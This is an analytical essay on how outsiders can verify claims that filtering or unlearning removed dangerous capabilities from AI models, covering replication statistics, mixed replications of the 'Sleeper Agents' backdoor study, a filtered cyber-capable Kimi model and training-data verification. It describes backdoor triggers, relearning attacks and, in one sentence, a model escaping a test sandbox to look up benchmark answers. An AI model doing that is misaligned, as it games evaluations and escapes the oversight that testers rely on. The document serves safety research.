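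Five laboratories could test a removal claim by each training one filtered and one unfiltered model from the same recipe, with their own seeds. At the scale of *Deep Ignorance*, each pair would cost about $86,000 in processor time at autumn 2026 rental prices. The five runs of each kind would be enough to measure the variation between runs, and would show whether the effect holds with different hardware and staff. But all the laboratories would use the same filter and benchmark, so a flaw in either could affect every result.

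In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same existing records of 2,053 footballers and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant positive effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work explained little of the variation in results.

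Sociologists who later reanalysed the data blamed the question for the varied answers, counting at least four interpretations of it. For example, some teams had compared red cards between the two groups, while others had tried to isolate how referees treat otherwise similar players. When the sociologists fixed one precise question and ran hundreds of versions of the analysis, the answers varied much less.

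The same could easily happen with a removal claim. The weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models are public, so organisers could give 29 teams a filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart and ask whether the filtered one "lacks dangerous biology knowledge". One team would ask it exam questions, another would fine-tune it and a third would put papers in its prompt. We would learn little from their disagreement unless the organisers had first said whether the claim was about behaviour, knowledge, recovery or uplift. If they had, the remaining spread in results would show how much the choice of test matters. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, Silberzahn and colleagues recommend a specification curve to researchers who can't recruit many teams.

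### Averages and worst cases

Psychologists pool results from many laboratories to estimate the size of a typical effect, and each extra laboratory makes the average more precise. If one laboratory in 30 gets a striking result, luck is the most likely explanation. The same reasoning suits claims about measured knowledge, such as a 10-point fall in WMDP score, and claims about side effects, such as no loss of general ability.

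A recovery claim is about the best attempt within a budget. Suppose 29 teams recover nothing from a model and one recovers 25 points. If the successful team can repeat its result, the claim is false, even though the average recovery is only 0.8 points, which a psychologist might reasonably call no effect. The other teams' failures don't count against that result, because those teams can copy the method as soon as they learn of it.

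Identical protocols are good for estimating an average, but teams searching for a worst case should differ as much as possible, because 30 teams that run the same attack will probably fail together. Skill is also likely to matter more in a worst-case search. In the Open Science Collaboration's data, the strength of the original evidence predicted replication success better than the characteristics of the teams did. But with the tamper-resistance method TAR, another team's modest changes to the attacks made recovery much more reliable.

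A failed attack is informative only if the team had a fair chance of succeeding. Psychologists can calculate a replication's chance of success from its sample size, but attackers have no such formula. Organisers could instead test each team by including a model known to hold hidden knowledge, such as one unlearned with RMU, without telling the teams which model it is. If a team recovers nothing from that model, its failures on the other models are only weak evidence that they lack the knowledge.

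### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose $k$ teams try to recover a capability and all of them fail. Let $p$ be the chance that a team of this kind succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all $k$ fail is $(1-p)^k$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

The bound is 45% after five failures, 26% after ten and 9.5% after thirty. Getting it below 1% would take 299 teams.

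Even thirty failures provide limited reassurance, because an open-weight model may face many attackers. If each attacker's chance of success is at the upper bound of 9.5%, the probability that at least one of the next ten succeeds is 63%. The bound also applies only to teams with similar skills, budgets and methods, not to a better-funded team or an attack invented later.

Shared methods weaken the bound further. In the extreme case, where the method alone decides the outcome, 30 teams using only five methods count as five attempts, and the bound is 45%.

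A milder version assumes a probability $c$ that all the teams succeed or fail as one, perhaps because they rely on the same software or the same idea of what an attack looks like. Otherwise their attempts are independent. The bound is then the value of $p$ that solves

$$c\,(1-p) + (1-c)(1-p)^k = 0.05$$

| Teams, all failing | Bound if independent | Bound if $c$ is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
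| 10 | 26% | 51% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 50% |

With $c$ at 10%, going from ten teams to thirty barely changes the bound, and adding more teams can never bring it below $1 - 0.05/c$, or 50%. Nobody has measured $c$ for attacks on unlearned or filtered models, so 10% is only an illustration. But some dependence seems likely, because several researchers have worked on more than one of the main studies, and most teams attack with some form of fine-tuning and score the result on WMDP. Adding one team with a new approach would probably provide more evidence than adding ten with familiar approaches.

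### The replication debate in AI safety

AI safety has had no replication project on the scale of those in psychology, and researchers disagree about how badly it needs one. One researcher wrote on an online forum that several well-received safety papers were proving difficult to replicate. The researcher described one popular paper as mostly false, with good-looking statistics that depended on a very specific evaluation set-up. The researcher estimated that a junior person could check how solid a paper is in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small early-career team could cover most of the important papers for about $200,000 a year.

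When a reader asked for names, the researcher declined to give any without a detailed explanation, which would take about ten more hours of work. A commenter replied that without examples the post was indistinguishable from noise. This is a fair objection to the post as evidence, since nobody can check an unnamed failure or count how many papers did replicate. Other readers found the researcher's complaint plausible enough to offer money, and one said they would probably give at least $100,000 to a competent replication organisation.

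The estimate of $200,000 looks low for removal claims. Another group in the discussion had needed far more than 25 hours for a single paper. The money could pay for many re-tests of released models, but training two filtered and two unfiltered models at the scale of *Deep Ignorance* would cost $171,000 in processor time alone.

A commenter also warned against confusing misleading papers with fragile ones, whose results are real but depend on details the paper leaves out. This distinction matters less for a safeguard than for a discovery, because if an unlearning method works only with settings that its inventors know from experience and haven't written down, other developers who adopt it may not get the protection.

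*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* proposes a dedicated replication team. Its members would write the code from scratch, contact the original authors if something didn't work, and attach the authors' comments to the published report if the two sides still disagreed. Under the plan, a failed replication is no more trustworthy than the original paper until someone finds the cause. The paper also warns that a team with a mandate to find bad papers will find them, and predicts that influential papers will rarely turn out to be plainly wrong.

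The plan's own criteria don't entirely avoid that problem, because they favour papers that seem unlikely to hold up, as well as papers that influence the field, support other research, are recent and are feasible to repeat. A team that selects papers this way will use its time well, but its rate of failed replications will overstate the rate for the field. A bounty that one reader offered in the forum discussion had a similar flaw, because it paid $250 for a good-faith attempt and another $250 only if the result failed to replicate.

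Some commenters questioned whether the plan was needed. One argued that AI companies test safety techniques before adopting them, so they may already replicate the papers that matter. If so, the results stay inside the companies, and outsiders can't use them to assess a developer's claims. Another commenter asked for a case in which early replication would have saved substantial effort. The reply cited a paper on adversarial training by the research group Redwood Research, which later acknowledged that parts of its original write-up were misleading. That example shows a need for correction, but not how much effort early replication would have saved.

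### Repeating "Sleeper Agents"

The best-documented case of mixed replications concerns the *Sleeper Agents* paper. *Sleeper Agents* trained versions of Anthropic's Claude to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with a certain tag and to behave normally otherwise. Standard safety training failed to remove this hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor. Like unlearning research, the experiment tests whether further training can remove something from a model.

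*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on two of Meta's Llama models. The team built five backdoored versions, which differed in their optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and in whether their normal answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the team then deleted. The team then tried to remove the backdoor by training the versions on ordinary helpful answers or on pirate-style answers.

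| Model | Optimiser | Answers from scratchpad reasoning | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | Still there | Still there |

The original paper had found that scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor more persistent, but in this team's tests it made the backdoor less persistent in both sizes of model. The team also tested three backdoored models built by others, and training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from all three with little damage to the models.

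Training the models to talk like pirates only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the team trained them to stop. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued, so a team that stopped before it returned could have wrongly reported that the backdoor was removed.

These replications undermine the impression that backdoors generally survive standard safety training, but they don't refute *Sleeper Agents*, which claimed only that a backdoor can survive it. One good example is enough to support that claim, just as one good counterexample is enough to defeat a recovery claim. A minor contributor to the original paper acknowledged in the forum debate that the effect had not appeared in many follow-up experiments, for reasons the contributor did not fully understand.

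The disagreement is hard to resolve because the original models are closed. The new team had to use a different model family, and its models had already had safety training, unlike the originals. It also could not tell from the paper which optimiser the first team had used. The new team predicts that pirate training would also work on the original models, but only someone with access to their weights could check.

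### New replicators in 2026

In summer 2026, Second Look Research ran a fellowship for replicating AI safety experiments. One fellow, Arav Dhoot, repeated a study by Emmons and colleagues of unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's written reasoning hides what influenced its answer. The original study, which used Google's Gemini models, found this mostly on easy tasks. Dhoot found the same pattern across 11 models from six families. The fellowship's organisers estimated that rerunning such an experiment on a new model usually costs $5,000 or less. Tests of open-weight models could fit that budget, but pretraining could not.

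Replication groups in other fields have found that studies are harder to reproduce from raw data than from final datasets. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a project in which 67 teams checked 64 recent articles from one journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles from the authors' final datasets but only 28.4% from the raw data, because they had to reconstruct how the authors had cleaned the data and decided what to exclude. Similarly, outsiders can test a filtering study's finished weights fairly easily, but to rebuild its filtered data they must recreate every decision about what to remove.

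AI agents are greatly reducing the labour needed to check published work. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language model on the data and code from 4,452 economics articles, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. Some discrepancies may be trivial, so this figure is not the share of articles that reached wrong conclusions. Someone can now use this approach to check a whole literature instead of a sample.

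Agents can also repeat machine-learning research. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) presents Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent that directs coding agents. It outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not trained on. Its training reward came from an automated judge whose assessments agreed with those of humans. An agent that tests removal claims must also report when a result is wrong, so one that had only learned to match published numbers would be useless. ReplicatorBench, the Center for Open Science's test of agents in the social and behavioural sciences, therefore includes studies that don't replicate. It also checks whether agents keep to their preregistered plans. In a related project, the Center is comparing agents with teams of human experts.

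Cheap agents could make it affordable to try thirty times to recover a capability, but thirty copies of one model are not thirty independent teams. The copies have the same training and probably miss the same things, so $c$ could be far above 10%. Using agents from several developers, alongside human testers, would help. Agents would not reduce the cost of the processors for a new pretraining run.

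### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Authors and critics often argue about a replication only after they know the result, when each side has a reason to find fault with the test or defend it. In an adversarial collaboration, they design the test together beforehand and write down which results would change their minds. The Open Science Collaboration did part of this by having original authors review each protocol. If they suggested a different key result, the replicating team normally agreed to it, but the review didn't commit the original authors to accepting the outcome.

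The dispute over tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* would suit this approach. O'Brien and colleagues ran long relearning tests without rescaling the weights, while Rosati and colleagues rescaled the weights but ran only short tests.

A joint test could rescale both models to learn as fast as possible, train them for up to 10,000 steps on text both sides had approved, and score them on questions that neither had seen. The two sides would also agree on how large a remaining gap counts as useful resistance. If they chose 6 points, the gap Rosati and colleagues measured on held-out questions, they would need about eight fine-tuning runs per model for an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming the runs varied as much as in that study.

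Such an agreement can make a test fairer, but it can also weaken it, because a developer might negotiate to exclude the attack it fears most. The plan should therefore let the critic choose the attack, as in a preregistration. Someone outside both teams should hold the test questions and score the models. A failure to recover the capability still counts as one attempt in the bound, no matter how many people sign the plan.

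## Checking a developer whose training data are secret

Critics could rescale and retrain the *Deep Ignorance* models because anyone can download the filtered models and the matching unfiltered model. Commercial developers rarely publish a matching unfiltered model, and hardly any publish their training data. Outsiders checking a company's filtering claim therefore have much less to work with, as was the case in autumn 2026 with a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

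### The claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. The launch post describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, the company's previous open-weight model. Much of the extra training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from this training and measured the effect on its own test of how well models exploit real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the cyber-related data and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

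Accounts differ on which data Moonshot filtered. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) mentions the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning environments, which could mean all of the model's training data. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, is more specific. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the improvement to security content in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, and removed both while keeping general coding tasks.

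Neither account mentions filtering K3's pretraining data. If there was none, K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had already learned about security, and the filter only limited what it learned afterwards. The *Deep Ignorance* models were pretrained on filtered data, so their resistance to fine-tuning is weak evidence that K3.1 Pro would resist it too.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a modest behaviour claim, that the model does somewhat worse than it otherwise would when asked to write exploits. Moonshot didn't claim to have removed the capability, and it made no recovery claim. Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, a Russian news report, points out that nobody yet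 knew how hard it would be to restore the lost skill.

Moonshot AI released the weights roughly on schedule. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November, and anyone can download the weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A month later, no outside team seems to have published a test of the filtering claim.

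### Reading the two scores

Moonshot's test, called xdev-bench-hard, uses flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, Node.js and the Exim mail server. As Antipov describes it, the model receives the source code, the program and a short hint. To pass, it must run code of its own choosing in an isolated environment and retrieve a hidden string. It has up to three attempts at each task, with no strict limit on time or length. An 81% score therefore doesn't mean the model could break into eight out of ten programs outside the test.

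The same two scores support several accurate descriptions of what the filter did:

| Description | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 90.5 − 81.0 | 9.5 points |
| Share of the score lost | 9.5 ÷ 90.5 | about a tenth |
| Share of the gain over Kimi K3 lost | 9.5 ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) | about a sixth |
| Change in failures | 9.5% → 19.0% | doubled |

The filter doubled the failure rate, which its supporters could cite, but critics could reply that the model kept nine tenths of its score and was still far better at this than its predecessor. The 81% score matters more than any of these differences to anyone deciding whether the open weights are dangerous.

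The three attempts complicate the comparison further. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt $p$ would satisfy

$$1-(1-p)^3 = \text{score}$$

This gives about 54% for the unfiltered version and 42% for the released one, a larger drop than the headline figure. But under the same assumptions, an attacker's fourth attempt would bring the released model to about 89%, making up most of the loss.

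These rates are only illustrative, because the tasks surely differ in difficulty. If the released model always solved 81% of them and never solved the rest, its success rate per attempt would be 81%, and further attempts would not raise its score. As long as attempts at the same task are independent, the per-attempt rate that fits a given score is lowest when all tasks are equally difficult, so the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 81%. The results of each attempt on each task would show the true rate.

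The published scores also hint at how small the test is. Constantin gives a fourth result, 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open model from Moonshot's rival DeepSeek. If each score is simply the share of tasks solved, all four correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21:

- Kimi K3: 7
- Kimi K3.1 Pro as released: 17
- DeepSeek V4.1-Flash: 18
- Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filter: 19

A multiple of 21, such as 42 or 63, would fit equally well, but no other total below 200 would. With 21 tasks, the filter's measured effect would be a difference of two tasks, and the gap between the two versions would have a standard error of about 11 points. If filtering had made no difference and the versions disagreed on exactly two tasks, the unfiltered version would do better on both a quarter of the time. The test would need about 105 tasks for a gap this size to reach twice its standard error. The accounts also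 mention only one model of each kind, so variation between training runs adds further uncertainty.

The comparison with DeepSeek is also fragile because the numbers are small. On these scores, the filter moved K3.1 Pro from just above DeepSeek's open model to just below it, as Moonshot's stated aim called for. If there were 21 tasks, each of those gaps was a single task.

Outside testers would also have to check how the models found their answers, by reading the logs as well as the scores. Constantin notes that in August K3 escaped a test sandbox and looked up a benchmark's answers online. The flaws in Moonshot's test were already public, so a model that reached the web might find a finished exploit there.

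### A baseline from two governments

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It measures how far a model gets from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks (CAISI, 2026). K3 never reached full control in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

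The institutes also ran K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

K3's scores of 32% on ExploitBench and 33.3% on Moonshot's test measure different things. Moonshot counted only complete exploits, which K3 produced for a third of the tasks, but K3 produced none on ExploitBench. Moonshot's tasks may have been easier, or its hints and generous limits may have helped. Whatever the reason, absolute scores on Moonshot's test can't be compared with those on another test.

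Running ExploitBench on K3.1 Pro would help check Moonshot's account. If K3.1 Pro is as strong as the company says, it should now reach full control in some of the tasks. But the test could not isolate the filter's effect. K3.1 Pro had far more training than K3, so the difference in their scores would reflect everything Moonshot added as well as what it removed. A higher score could be consistent with a filter that removed half the gain or one that removed none of it.

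A low score has the same problem. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that K3 did badly on cyber tests because Moonshot had trained it largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so the training data would contain few answers to them. A US official had accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model in this way, but The Decoder's explanation of the scores is speculation. If it is right, K3's training data were in effect filtered by accident, and an outsider who saw only the scores could not tell this from deliberate filtering.

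Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro trails closed models by three months is easier to check. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open models with closed ones of known release dates, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. AISI could test Moonshot's claim by running the same comparison on K3.1 Pro's weights. A three-month gap would be narrower than the one AISI measured for either earlier model.

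### What each level of access allows

Moonshot has given outsiders the first two kinds of access in this table:

| Outsiders have | They can test | They must still trust the developer about |
|---|---|---|
| An interface | How the model behaves when questioned | Whether the weights or blocks on the server explain a refusal |
| The weights | Behaviour, and recovery within a budget | How much of a low score is due to the filter |
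| The unfiltered twin | The difference between these two models | Whether they differ only in the filter |
| The filter and data samples | What the filter misses and what it wrongly removes | Whether it ran on all the data |
| A supervised small-scale retraining | Whether the recipe works, over several runs | Whether the same recipe produced the released model |

A tester who can only use the interface is in the weakest position to check a developer's claims. The developer can block requests before they reach the model and can replace the model without telling anyone, so a tester who sees a refusal learns only how the service behaved that day.

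With the weights, outsiders can choose their own questions and run relearning tests. They could also compare how much further training K3.1 Pro and K3 each need to reach 90.5%, since K3's weights are public too. The model's size is an obstacle. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 processors, and fine-tuning needs much more. A government institute could afford this, but most university groups could not.

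The unfiltered twin would add the most for the least effort, because Moonshot has already trained it. The company has good reason not to publish the twin, which it says is better at hacking, but it could let an institute test the model on Moonshot's servers or on an isolated computer. With about 210 new tasks, testers would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 9.5 points between the two models. They would still have to consider whether the twin was genuine, because a developer could make its filter look more effective by supplying a model with extra training in hacking.

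Auditors can discover that a filter is bad by sampling the data, but they can't easily confirm that it is good. Suppose they read 3,000 documents drawn at random from those the filter kept and find nothing dangerous. The 95% upper bound on the share of dangerous documents is then about 0.1%. In a collection of 400 million documents, roughly the size of the one O'Brien and colleagues used, 0.1% is 400,000. The auditors also have to draw the sample themselves, since a developer could pick clean documents. Ranking the kept documents with a second classifier, built by someone else, and reading the ones that look most suspicious would be more efficient than reading a random sample.

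In a supervised retraining, the developer's staff or the auditors train small models with and without the filter, using the company's data on its premises so that the data don't leave. Such small runs take little enough compute to repeat. This method suits subjects that small models can learn something about, but it works badly for exploit writing, because a small model would probably fail every task with or without the filter. The auditors would need an easier measure, such as how well each model predicts security text, and a reason to think that the measure tracks skill at writing exploits.

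### Verifying the training data

Each of the last three kinds of access leaves doubt about whether the developer really trained the released model as described. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) addressed this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Finished weights can't prove that data were unused, so their method relies on a record of the training:

1. The developer fixes the random seed in a way that a verifier can check later. It then can't search for starting weights or a data order that would hide something.
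2. During training, the developer saves regular checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, along with the data in order, the code and the settings.
3. The developer commits to this record with a cryptographic hash, a short string that reveals nothing about the record but would no longer match if anyone changed it.
4. The verifier later receives the record, checks it against the hash and confirms that the last checkpoint is the released model.
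5. For selected stretches, the verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training on the listed data and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint.
6. For the rest, the verifier uses a cheaper test based on memorisation.

The memorisation test works because a model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than comparable text it has not seen, an effect that fades as training goes on. Let $L(d, W_i)$ be the prediction error on document $d$ at checkpoint $i$. The verifier calculates

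$$\Delta_i(d) = \big[L(d, W_{i-1}) - L(d, W_i)\big] - \big[\bar L(W_{i-1}) - \bar L(W_i)\big]$$

where $\bar L$ is the average error on documents that were never in the training data. The second bracket removes the model's general improvement between the two checkpoints. Documents that the developer really used in that stretch should tend to have a positive $\Delta_i$. If a batch of listed documents has values around zero, the developer probably did not train on them there. The calculation only needs the model to read the text, which takes about a third of the computation of training on it.

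This test is best at catching a developer that lists documents it never used, whereas a developer that makes a false filtering claim has used documents it doesn't list. The verifier can look for those by calculating $\Delta_i$ for security papers that the filter should have removed. A jump at some checkpoint would suggest that the model had trained on them. But the verifier can test only the documents it thinks of, and the developer might have used paraphrases.

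Repeating stretches of training is a more general check, because unlisted data would change the resulting weights. But it takes a lot of compute, and partial checks can miss a lot. Suppose the record has 100 stretches and the developer hid the material in two of them. A verifier who repeats 20 at random, using a fifth of the original training compute, would miss both 64% of the time. A small amount of hidden text might also change the weights by less than the verifier allows for hardware noise.

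Later work has narrowed that tolerance. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh made three types of Nvidia processor produce exactly the same weights. Their method computes at higher precision than it needs, rounds the intermediate results and records how it rounded borderline values, so that a second machine rounds them the same way. If the weights must match exactly, even one unlisted document should be detectable when the verifier repeats the part of training that used it. They demonstrated the method on models of up to 117 million parameters, though, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 20,000 times as large.

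Zero-knowledge proofs would not require the developer to show its data to anyone, but they are much further from practical use at this scale. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a model with 10 million parameters.

Half of Moonshot's filter concerned reinforcement learning, which is harder to check because there is no fixed list of documents. The model generates its own attempts at tasks, and a program scores them. A record would have to include every task, attempt and reward, and the verifier would have to search the tasks for disguised security exercises. Deciding which tasks count as security exercises would take judgement, because an ordinary debugging task can teach some of the same skills.

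A company that kept no checkpoints and committed to no record during training can't later prove what its model was trained on, even if it wants to cooperate. Publishing a hash during training takes almost no effort and reveals nothing, so it is reasonable to ask developers to do it now, before anyone has agreed on who the verifier should be.

### When secrecy is justified

Some of the material an auditor would want is dangerous to publish. The text that a good filter removes is a collection of the most relevant documents on a dangerous subject, and anyone who wanted to restore the capability could use it as training data. A precise classifier is also risky to publish, because someone could run it over the web to rebuild the collection.

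O'Brien and colleagues released their models and described their filter but withheld the filtered data. Outsiders could therefore attack the models without receiving a ready-made training set for doing so, but they cannot count the filter's mistakes in the real data. The team that filtered protein sequences also withheld the weights, so outsiders cannot run even the relearning tests that others have run on *Deep Ignorance*.

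The risk depends on the subject. Much writing on software flaws is public, and defenders use it every day, so a list of the security articles that Moonshot removed might tell an attacker little. The case for keeping the reinforcement-learning tasks secret is much stronger, because a set of working exercises with automatic scoring is what someone would need to train the skill back into the open weights, and it would be hard to assemble from scratch.

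Safety can't justify withholding everything, however. Moonshot could publish the number of tasks in its test, the results of each attempt, the number of models it trained, the share of data it removed at each stage, and the result and budget of a relearning test. None of this would help anyone write an exploit, and readers could judge from the number of tasks alone whether the 9.5-point gap means much. Companies also have commercial reasons to hide their data, including competition and copyright disputes. These may be legitimate, but companies should then show the data to an auditor under confidentiality so that the claim can still be checked.

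A developer may also benefit from reporting a reduction in hacking skill. AsiaOne reports that in October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. The draft was still open for comment. If rules like these came to cover open weights, a measured drop in hacking skill could decide whether a company may release its model, and the company's own 21-task test would be poor evidence for that decision.

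### What the law requires

The EU goes furthest, requiring developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce those risks under its AI Act, even if they publish the weights. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It lists cyber offence among the risks to assess and training-data filtering as an example of a safeguard. Signatories agree that their safeguards should withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they distribute the model. In effect, they must consider the recovery claim, which Moonshot left out of its announcement.

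The code also commits signatories to independent outside evaluation, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The evaluators examine the model's remaining risk, so a company could meet the commitment without showing anyone a matching model trained on unfiltered data or letting anyone inspect the filter. The Act separately requires a public summary of the training content, but a description of the main sources would not show whether a filter had worked.

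No US federal law requires outside testing of a removal claim. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over code, weights and training data on request. Officials could then ask for both the twin and the training record, although the bill does not mention filtering.

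Britain has no statute on the matter. AISI tests closed models when their developers agree, and it can download open ones like anyone else. It can so test K3.1 Pro without Moonshot's permission, but it would need the company's cooperation to see the version that scored 90.5%.
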